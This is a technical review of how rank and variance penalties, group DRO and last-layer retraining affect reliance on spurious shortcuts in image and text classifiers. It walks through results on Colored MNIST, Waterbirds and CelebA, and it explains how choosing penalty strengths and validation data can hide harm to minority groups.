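*Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) measured effective rank in networks trained on data with shortcuts of different strengths. The datasets were Corrupted CIFAR-10 and a ten-digit Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own usual background colour. The effective rank of the last hidden layer fell as the shortcut became more reliable, both in convolutional networks and in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

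Accuracy on test images without the correlation fell too. On Colored MNIST it was 99.9% after training with random colours, 88.3% when 95% of training images had their digit's usual colour, and 13.6% when 99.5% did. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 78.7%, 46.2% and 20.9%.

Relative to the size of the whole matrix, the largest singular values were about the same with and without a shortcut, or slightly larger with one. The remaining singular values fell off much faster in the network trained with a shortcut. Its hidden values also formed blocks that rose and fell together.

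These measurements alone do not show that the networks had discarded the core feature. In the two-variable example, effective rank falls as the correlation rises even if the representation holds both features perfectly, as long as it is measured on examples with the same correlation. Neural collapse also lowers effective rank, since ten fully collapsed classes occupy only nine directions whichever feature separates them. The experiments in which Park and colleagues deliberately lowered the rank are more informative.

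### A penalty that makes hidden values redundant

Their "rank loss" uses the correlation Cᵢⱼ between hidden values i and j over a batch of examples:

ℓ = −Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} Cᵢⱼ²

This loss uses no labels. Because of the minus sign, training lowers it by making the hidden values more strongly correlated, positively or negatively. If every pair were perfectly correlated, the centred representation would lie along a single direction.

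Correlations do not depend on scale, so a network cannot lower this loss by shrinking its hidden layer and enlarging the final weights, as it can with a plain variance penalty. But it can still keep the loss low without discarding the core feature. Suppose two hidden values are 10s + c and 10s − c, where c is the core feature, and s and c are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The correlation between the two values is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, but a classifier could still recover c by giving them opposite weights, since their difference is 2c. In principle, then, the loss does not prevent a network from using the core feature, but it makes that feature a small difference between large, similar numbers, which is harder to learn.

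Park and colleagues added the rank loss to ordinary training on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. In each dataset, the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of training images. On the first two, minority-group accuracy fell sharply as the penalty strength increased, while majority-group accuracy was much less affected. On Waterbirds, where they plotted the four groups separately, the average accuracy on the minority groups also fell.

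Two further experiments give exact figures, in percent. The chest X-rays come from two collections, and a model can use an image's collection as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

| Training data | Shortcut agrees | Majority accuracy, without and with penalty | Minority accuracy, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 60% | 99.5, 96.3 | 97.8, 38.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 90% | 95.2, 96.6 | 29.8, 17.1 |

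The Colored MNIST result is the clearest case of amplification. The shortcut was so weak that the ordinary network hardly relied on colour, and the penalty created nearly all of the gap between the two groups.

The penalty can also make a network use a second shortcut. In a version of the dataset with two background colours, the left colour matched the digit 99% of the time and the right one 95%. The network trained without the penalty relied mostly on the left colour. When only the right colour was wrong, it still classified 96.6% of images correctly, compared with 41.6% for the network trained with the penalty.

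These digits have no label noise, and Ahuja and colleagues' penalty on total variance raised accuracy on a similar dataset. The rank loss does not depend on total variance and rewards redundancy. The different outcomes suggest that the two kinds of penalty should be treated separately.

### Reconstructing images from the representation

To see what the penalty removes, Park and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild images from their frozen representations. They applied it to minority images, in which the colour did not match the digit.

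Without the penalty, the decoder reproduced both the digit and the colour well, so the network had kept the digit's shape in its representation despite training on data with a 95% correlation between digit and colour. With a penalty strength of 50, the decoder still reproduced the colour but blurred the digit, and often changed it into the digit that usually had that colour.

This is close to what happens when only c + s remains. The representation no longer contains the information needed to separate the two features when they disagree. Retraining the final classifier on balanced data could correct the ordinary network, but could not restore a shape the representation had lost.

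### Using the biased model to find minority examples

Park and colleagues had a practical reason for amplifying the shortcut. Training a model to ignore a shortcut is easier if one knows which examples contradict it, and a model that relies heavily on the shortcut will misclassify those examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier with the rank loss.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
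3. Train a second model without the rank loss, giving these examples more weight.

An ordinary network detects minority examples poorly because it memorises many of them and so classifies them correctly. In the table, recall is the share of minority examples that the first model flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to the minority group.

| Dataset | Precision, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | Precision, rank loss | Recall, rank loss |
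|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 85.6% | 19.8% | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 0.1% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
| Waterbirds | 37.8% | 11.7% | 54.8% | 55.0% |

On Waterbirds, the method still misses almost half the minority group, and almost half the images it flags are from the majority group. Just Train Twice, an earlier method that limits memorisation by stopping the first model's training early, had a precision and recall of about 49% on the same dataset.

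On the chest X-rays, the second model classified 56.8% of the minority group correctly. The best competing method, which uses shortcut labels, reached 50.4%. But on the digits with two background colours, the second model correctly classified only 18.3% of the images in which both colours were misleading.

The method can also use unlabelled images. SimCLR, a contrastive method, learns a representation by matching altered copies of the same image. Park and colleagues trained one SimCLR network normally and another with the rank loss, then fitted a linear classifier to each. They used the rank-penalised model's errors to choose which examples to weight more heavily for the normal one. The table gives minority-group accuracy in percent. The first two tasks use UTKFace, a collection of face photographs.

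| Label, with shortcut | Ordinary SimCLR | SimCLR with rank loss | More weight on ordinary SimCLR's errors | More weight on the penalised model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, with age | 36.4 | 26.6 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Race, with gender | 56.3 | 50.9 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| Make-up, with gender | 46.9 | 43.9 | 50.1 | 58.4 |

Here too, the rank loss by itself hurt mainly the minority group. If the test sets give both groups equal weight, the reported averages imply that majority-group accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 points on any of the three tasks.

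On the first task, most of the final gain came from reweighting, which works fairly well even when it uses the ordinary network's errors. On the other two, most of the gain came from the rank loss. The reported gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on the minority group in the test data.

### Spreading the representation over more directions

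If concentrating the representation amplifies a shortcut, spreading it out might help. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* (Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues) finds that shortcuts dominate the strongest directions early in contrastive training, which leads to a low-rank representation. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) adds a regulariser that needs no labels and favours equal variance in every direction. The paper reports consistent improvements in robustness and transfer to new tasks for both SimCLR and SimSiam, a related method that does not push different images apart.

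Both approaches are spectral regularisation, but this one has the opposite aim to Park and colleagues' rank loss, so the two sets of results agree. However, Park and colleagues were less successful when they tried to reverse their effect. Explicitly decorrelating the hidden values in SimCLR did not remove the bias. VICReg, which discourages correlated hidden values as part of its normal training, had lower minority-group accuracy than SimCLR on both UTKFace tasks (32.3% and 51.0%) and slightly higher accuracy on the make-up task (48.6%).

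Decorrelating hidden values can leave their variances unequal. For example, three uncorrelated values with variances of 100, 1 and 1 still have almost all their variance in one direction. This may explain part of the difference between VICReg and SimCLR, but the two methods differ in other ways too.

A flatter spectrum does not always produce a better classifier. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a variant of SimCLR that nearly doubled the number of dominant directions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The variant was more accurate than SimCLR on three of five datasets and slightly less accurate on the other two. Equalising the variances strengthens every weak direction, whether it contains a neglected core feature, noise, or a faint shortcut such as a rare watermark.

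### Elastic Representation

The main evidence against the idea that low rank is harmful comes from Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*. They penalise the last hidden layer Φ with two terms:

average loss + λ₁‖Φ‖_* + λ₂‖Φ‖²_F

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares, so it penalises total variance if the hidden values have mean zero. The combination is modelled on the elastic net, a regression method that uses both an L1 and an L2 penalty. The nuclear norm is meant to remove weak directions, and the Frobenius norm is meant to keep the nuclear norm from dropping one of two correlated core features, such as a bird's head and its wing.

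Wen and colleagues started from networks pretrained on general images or text and used small penalties, with λ₁ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ and λ₂ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The entries are worst-group accuracies in percent. The results in the last column come from penalising the weights of the final layer instead of the representation.

| Dataset | No penalty | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm | Both norms | Weight decay |
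|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| CelebA | 45.0 | 44.1 | 43.9 | 52.6 | 44.8 |
| CivilComments | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 60.5 | – |

The combined penalty had the best result on each dataset. On Waterbirds, however, weight decay improved on the unpenalised result almost as much, so the gain there does not depend on changing the spectrum of the representation. The unpenalised results come from earlier papers, so small differences in training may account for part of the improvement.

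The average accuracies on Waterbirds, which appear to fall from 97.1% to 89.5%, are probably not comparable. Nearly a quarter of the birds are waterbirds, and half of the waterbirds in the test set are on land. A model that gets only 70% of waterbirds on land right cannot be right on 97.1% of the test images. The higher figure must therefore be an average weighted by each group's share of the training data, and the lower one may not be.

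On CelebA the penalty seems to have acted on the rare class more than on the shortcut. As either norm's strength increased, accuracy rose for both blond women and blond men and fell for everyone else, even though only blond men contradict the usual link between hair colour and gender. When Wen and colleagues cut the number of people with other hair colours to about 1%, the pattern reversed, and the penalty helped those people, who were now the rare class.

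The penalty also improved methods that use group labels. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 83.3% to 90.2% for a method that weights groups by the inverse of their size, and from 86.3% to 91.4% for one that minimises the loss of the worst group. A more recent method, which starts from a balanced subset and gradually adds data, gained at most 0.4 points on any dataset.

One theorem bounds a linear model's error on data like the training data. A second result shows that adding the L2 penalty makes a regression more likely to keep both of two correlated features, but this result does not distinguish core features from shortcuts. Neither result establishes robustness to a shortcut. In a simulation, the L1 penalty alone set 49% of the core weights and 68% of the shortcut weights to zero. Adding the L2 penalty reduced these figures to 35% and 56%, so the model kept more of both.

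### Limiting the rank of a correction

A low-rank constraint can also be useful when it applies to a change in the classifier rather than to the representation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network normally on 80% of the training data and uses the remaining 20% to correct its final layer.

They first give each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so that likely errors count more. They then compute the covariance of the representations with these weights and keep its k strongest directions, the columns of a matrix V. The corrected output is

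f(x) + AᵀVᵀz(x)

where z(x) is the unchanged representation. Training adjusts only the small matrix A, which has k rows and one column per class.

Without using any group labels, they obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Rank-limited correction |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% |
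| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.3% |

Retraining the whole final layer did less well, reaching 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert. On Waterbirds, its standard deviation over three runs was 4.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the limited correction.

The number of minority examples may explain the difference. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, too few to determine the thousands of weights in a full final layer. Limiting the rank reduces the variance of the fitted weights, as ridge regression does, but without pulling the original classifier's weights towards zero.

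The choice of directions matters as much as their number. In a synthetic task with several minority groups, each needing its own direction, accuracy recovered only when the correction used at least as many directions as there were minority groups. Using the directions of greatest ordinary variance, without the error weights, gave no improvement at any rank. Those directions mostly held the features of the majority group and irrelevant variation.

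Gourabathina and colleagues note that the method cannot recover a feature the network failed to encode, because it leaves the representation unchanged. It suits a network like the one where Park and colleagues' decoder could still reconstruct the digit, but it would not repair the network they trained with their rank loss.

### Large learning rates and compressible networks

A network can be compressible without having a low effective rank. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy a network keeps after losing some of its neurons or filters, and how well a small share of the hidden values can approximate the representation of a single image.

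Suppose ten equally common classes each activate a different hidden value. Each image then activates only one of the ten values, so the representation is highly compressible. But the matrix of hidden values for all images, before centring, has ten equal singular values, so its effective rank is the highest possible for ten hidden values.

Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved both robustness and compressibility until training became unstable. Their tests included Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, images combining two digits or a digit and a photograph, and CelebA and Waterbirds with a pretrained transformer. Networks trained with large learning rates also separated the classes better and relied more on core features. Changing the batch size, the momentum or an L1 or L2 weight penalty did not give a consistently better combination of these properties, although adding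 a weight penalty to a large learning rate sometimes improved the balance further.

Their explanation is that a large learning rate makes the outputs grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut, so it makes confident mistakes on the minority group. Suppose 5% of examples are in the minority group and the outputs are +m or −m, where the shortcut determines the sign. Under logistic loss, the minority group supplies 5% of the total gradient magnitude on the outputs when m is near 0, 28% at m = 2 and 89% at m = 5. The resulting large updates reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut.

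Puli and colleagues suggested almost the reverse, that a large learning rate helps by preventing margins from growing. Barsbey and colleagues support their own account by showing that test accuracy correlated closely with the largest share of a batch's loss that minority examples contributed during training. This correlation does not establish the cause, but it is more direct evidence than Puli and colleagues had.

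### Why the results disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because papers use "low rank" and "compression" for different things. Ghanooni and colleagues raise the effective rank of the representation, Gourabathina and colleagues limit only the rank of a correction to the classifier, and Barsbey and colleagues measure which neurons a network relies on. None of these results contradicts the finding that a redundant representation favours the shortcut, but the nuclear norm in Elastic Representation is harder to reconcile with it.

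In the simplest case, a matrix is fitted by minimising half the squared error plus a penalty. A nuclear-norm penalty of strength 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from every singular value, stopping at zero, so 9.85, 1, 1, 1 become 9.35, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and the effective rank falls from 0.80 to 0.55. A squared Frobenius penalty divides all four values by the same number, which leaves the effective rank unchanged. The nuclear norm therefore changes the effective rank in the same way as the rank loss. It would harm the minority group if the directions with small singular values separated the core feature from the shortcut, but removing those directions could help if they held mostly noise or background detail.

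Pretraining affects what the weak directions contain, because a network that has already learned to recognise many objects may represent their shapes strongly from the start. But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the rank loss reduced minority-group accuracy both when Park and colleagues trained a network from scratch, on Colored MNIST, and when they used pretrained networks, on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds.

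The strength of the penalty probably matters more. Park and colleagues used a strength of 35 to find minority examples on Colored MNIST. At that strength, the rank loss can change the objective by as much as 35, even if the squared correlations are averaged over all pairs, whereas guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a classification loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Wen and colleagues kept their penalties small enough not to overwhelm the classification loss. They also stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest, which would also help to avoid a harmful solution. However, the raw strengths of the two penalties are not comparable because they multiply different quantities, and Park and colleagues also found harm at strengths between 0.01 and 0.5 in their SimCLR experiments.

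Park and colleagues tested a nuclear norm in place of the rank loss when training the biased SimCLR model. The second model's minority-group accuracy was 53.9% for gender with age as the shortcut and 52.1% for make-up. These figures are 0.9 and 2.0 points above those from reweighting the ordinary network's errors, while the rank loss gained 6.5 and 8.3 points. The nuclear norm was therefore much less effective at exposing the minority group, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the nuclear norm alone did little clear harm.

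## Choosing the penalty strength and checking for amplification

Practitioners usually choose the penalty strength by training models at several strengths and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, which are examples set aside from the training pool. The shortcut still works on those examples, so a model that relies on it scores well.

In the worked example with core noise v = 0.5, the strongly penalised classifier scores 95.1% on such validation data, while one that uses only the core feature scores 92%. Choosing by validation accuracy would therefore select a classifier that classifies only 3% of the minority group correctly. Ridge regression has a similar problem, because reliance on the shortcut is still rising with the penalty at the strength that gives the lowest test loss.

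The same thing happens with real images. When Sagawa and colleagues raised weight decay far above its usual strength in ordinary training on Waterbirds, average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a 39-point loss in that group lowers an average weighted by training frequency by less than half a point. On CelebA, average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. That 3.3-point drop could be sampling error, but selecting the penalty by average accuracy would still have favoured the stronger one, which did not help the worst group.

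Choosing when to stop training carries the same risk. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) added a penalty to a method that gives more weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong. In one CelebA experiment with a high penalty strength, the saved model with the best average validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy reached 73.9%.

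### A tuning comparison on Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues measured how much the choice of validation data matters on the original, two-class "anticausal" Colored MNIST. They trained each penalised method at 25 settings and chose the best setting twice, once with validation images from the training environments and once with 2,500 images from the test environment. The entries are test accuracies in percent, and the prefix IB marks the methods with the penalty on total variance.

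| Validation images | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 17.2 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Like the test data | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |

A caption in the paper's appendix assigns the second row to the colour-shifted dataset, but the figures match the main results for this dataset. Using up to four times as many validation images made little difference. When the validation images resembled the training data, every result stayed between 16.3% and 19.2%.

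Validating on images like the training data fails here because the colour rule is right on 85% of those images and the digit rule on only 75%. A setting that removed the shortcut completely would therefore score ten points lower than one that left it in place. On the colour-shifted dataset, where both ways of tuning gave nearly the same result, the digit determines the label and the colour rule is right about 95% of the time, so using the digit does not lower validation accuracy.

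The variance penalty alone scored 50.2%, which is what a two-class model scores by guessing. This is higher than 16.8% because a network that relies on a misleading shortcut does worse than chance. Tuning probably selected a penalty strong enough to suppress the network's outputs. The 25 strengths were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 18,000, so the two weakest were 0.1 and about 750, and the experiment provides little evidence about moderate strengths. IRM's 67.0% is a real gain, close to the 70.4% of a model trained on images whose colours were unrelated to the label.

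Tuning on test-like data also assumes that someone already has labelled examples from deployment. With 2,500 of them, it might be better to train on some.

### How many minority examples validation needs

A more realistic option is to take validation data from the training pool, label the groups, and choose the penalty strength by worst-group accuracy. This works only if the smallest group has enough validation examples.

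Suppose a model's true accuracy on the minority group is 70%. An estimate from 20 examples has a standard error of about 10 points. If 25 models all have this accuracy and their estimation errors are independent, the best of them will appear to score about 90%. With 500 examples, the best model's accuracy would be overstated by only about 4 points.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case with only two minority examples in the validation data, and warns that a large search could select a model that classifies both correctly by chance. A model that gets half the minority group right has a one in four chance of doing so. It is therefore safer to compare a few widely spaced penalty strengths than many close ones, and to measure the chosen model's accuracy on separate data.

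### A test for amplification

Worst-group accuracy at a single strength does not show what the penalty did. The following procedure compares models that differ only in the penalty:

1. Train at several strengths, including zero, from the same starting weights and with the same order of batches. Repeat this with several sets of starting weights.
2. At each strength, record training accuracy, average test accuracy and the test accuracy of every group.
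3. Exchange the shortcut in the test images, for example by pasting each bird onto the other background, and count how often the prediction changes.
4. Freeze the network, refit its last layer on data in which all groups are equally common, and measure the groups again.

The shared starting point matters because small changes in training can alter which features a network learns. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) uses a similar design to compare datasets rather than penalties. Tsoy and Konstantinov train two networks side by side from identical weights, one on images with a random shortcut and one on images where the shortcut nearly always matches the label. They then test both on images with a random shortcut.

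In the second step, amplification is present if minority accuracy falls while majority accuracy holds steady or rises. If accuracy drops by a similar amount in every group, or training accuracy falls to chance, the penalty is probably just too strong.

Exchanging the shortcut in the third step directly measures how much the model relies on it, and this test can use every test image, not just the rare minority ones. In the worked example at v = 0.5, the exchange changes 35% of predictions without the penalty and 97% with a strong one. These figures equal the gap between majority and minority accuracy. When the shortcut can't be exchanged cleanly, as with gender in a photograph of a face, reliance has to be judged from group accuracies instead. Pasting can also leave visible edges that affect the prediction, so it helps to paste some birds onto a new background of the same kind as a control.

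The refit in the fourth step comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). They observed that ordinary networks learn features of both the object and the background, and proposed fitting a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses the same refit to measure how much core information a representation holds.

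The refit makes it possible to split the damage in two. Let E(λ) be the minority-group error at penalty strength λ and B(λ) the error after refitting. Then

E(λ) − E(0) = [(E(λ) − B(λ)) − (E(0) − B(0))] + [B(λ) − B(0)].

The first bracket is the part that a new last layer can repair, and the second is the loss of usable core information from the representation. Tsoy and Konstantinov split the effect of a skewed dataset in the same way.

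In the worked example, the strong penalty raises minority error from 35% to 97%. Refitting the classifier brings the error down to 8% in both cases because the two features are fixed, so all of the damage is in the classifier. If a penalty has instead reduced the representation to the single direction c + s, the damage is in the representation, and refitting cannot bring minority accuracy above chance.

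A variance penalty may have shrunk the hidden values, in which case a refitted last layer with a fixed weight penalty would do worse only because it needs larger weights. Rescaling each hidden value to unit variance before refitting avoids this. Even if the refit does poorly, earlier layers may still encode the core feature. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks can discard important attributes towards the last layer. Refitting a classifier on features selected from all layers significantly improved its worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's measurements, in which early layers contributed mostly to encoding the shortcut and deep layers mostly to forgetting the core feature.

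### Training for the worst group

Group labels can do more than select a model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses them in training and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over f of max over g of (average loss of f in group g).

In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high.

Group DRO alone changes little for a large network. Once the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, including the worst, so the objective no longer distinguishes a good solution from a bad one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with much stronger regularisation, either raising the weight-decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA, or stopping training early. The entries are worst-group test accuracies in percent.

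| Dataset and objective | Usual regularisation | Strong weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, ERM | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |

As with equal group weights, strong weight decay helped only when the objective protected the smallest group. A strongly penalised network cannot fit every example, so the objective determines which ones it fits poorly. On Waterbirds, ERM fit the smallest group poorly, and its worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

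Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the strongly penalised group DRO model on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training concentrates on the small group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

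After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Giving every group equal total weight reached 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8% on the same datasets. On MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help the language model, and the gain came from early stopping.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs them only for a smaller held-out set, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) notes. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds and from 43.9% to 80.6% on CelebA. It can repair only the classifier, so it suits a network whose representation still passes the refit test.

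### Treating core and shortcut directions differently

A penalty can also use group labels to decide which part of the representation to suppress. In SCER (Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization), Park, Kim and colleagues compute the mean representation of each combination of label and background. The average difference between backgrounds within a class gives a shortcut direction, Δ_spur. The average difference between classes on the same background gives a core direction, Δ_core. For a classifier with weights β, training minimises

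worst-group loss + λ_spur · (β·Δ_spur)/SD − λ_core · (β·Δ_core)/SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the classifier's output, and the two terms average over the classes. The first added term measures how far a change of background moves the output, and the second how far a change of class moves it. Dividing by the standard deviation means that the network cannot lower the penalty by rescaling its hidden values.

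In the worked example, changing the background moves the output by 2r and changing the class moves it by 2, where r is the relative weight on the shortcut. Reducing r from a positive value lowers the penalty at every level of core noise, which is not true of an ordinary variance penalty. But the penalty keeps falling when r becomes negative, so the worst-group loss is needed to keep r from overshooting zero.

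Park and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for SCER of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 76.8% on MultiNLI. Their Waterbirds comparison overstates SCER's advantage, because their group DRO baseline scored 78.6%, whereas Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with careful tuning. Compared with the better-tuned group DRO figures, SCER scores about the same on Waterbirds, 2.5 points higher on CelebA and slightly lower on MultiNLI.

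SCER has a clearer advantage over group DRO when minority examples are very rare. On a two-class Colored MNIST with label noise, its lead was 2.1 points when the correlation was 95%. At 99%, SCER reached 56.0% and group DRO 38.7%. When one of the four groups was missing from training, the figures were 59.6% and 44.1%. Group DRO cannot give weight to a group with no examples, but examples from the other class still show how changing the colour affects the representation, which may be why SCER's penalty helps.

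### A robust classifier on a biased representation

A model can have high worst-group accuracy even if its representation still contains the shortcut. To test this on CelebA, Deng and colleagues trained a mid-sized image network with group DRO, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer to the ordinary, biased training data. The refit test uses balanced data instead.

The group DRO model's worst-group accuracy was 86.3% with its original last layer but 40.7% with the new one, almost the same as that of a network trained by ERM (40.0%). Deng and colleagues then added a penalty on the distance between the mean representations of men and women with the same hair colour. This raised worst-group accuracy only slightly with the original last layer, to 88.0%, but raised it to 64.1% with the new one. All figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at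 most 3.5 points.

The 40.7% shows that gender was still easy to use, but it is not evidence that the group DRO classifier itself relied on gender. In the worked example, a new classifier fitted to biased data gets 65% of the minority group right whenever both features are available, no matter how good the old classifier was. An easily used gender feature matters if someone later reuses the network and trains a new last layer on biased data. It also matters when choosing a penalty, because two strengths can give the same worst-group accuracy but leave very different representations.

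The protection was partial. A separate linear classifier could still predict gender from the penalised representation with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%. When Deng and colleagues resumed ordinary training of the whole network for 30 epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 44.4% with the penalty and 42.6% without it.

Another version of the penalty targets the share of total variance along the line between the average man and the average woman. In a single run with last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 79.6% without a penalty, 81.1% with the within-class penalty and 38.3% with the total-variance version. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so this line also carries information about hair colour, and suppressing variance along it removes part of the core feature.

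### When nobody knows the groups

Without group labels, the most useful substitute is validation data in which the shortcut is less reliable than in training. The method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with no group labels in training or model selection, compared with 90.9% with them. It chose the model by average validation accuracy, which usually hides the shortcut, but the Waterbirds validation set, like the test set, splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background scores badly. Photographs from a new location or a different season might serve the same purpose.

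Labelling a few examples is another option. The same method reached 89.8% accuracy with a reference set of about 60 images, around 1% of the training and validation data. Accuracy fell to 82.5% when 30% of the class labels in the reference set were wrong.

Retraining the last layer can also help without group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* that retraining on held-out data was surprisingly effective, and that in some cases a significant part of the gain came solely from balancing the classes. A study that reports such a gain should therefore compare against a class-balanced baseline before crediting a penalty with removing a shortcut.

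Other methods infer the groups, for example by training a deliberately biased model and treating its errors as likely minority examples. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* tunes its settings on the worst accuracy among the groups it discovers. Park and colleagues combined SCER with groups inferred by an existing method and reached an average accuracy of 72.6% on Colored MNIST, compared with 68.2% for group DRO with the same groups. The standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0 points, so the difference is uncertain. The inferred groups matched the true ones in over 95% of cases, and such close agreement is unlikely when the shortcut is subtler.

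Comparing the predictions of models trained with different penalty strengths can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. In the worked example, moving from no penalty to a strong one changes about 38 predictions per 1,000 images drawn from the training distribution. About 31 of these are for minority examples that the unpenalised model classified correctly, although the minority group makes up only 5% of the data. Someone looking through the 38 images would see mostly cows on sand and camels on grass.
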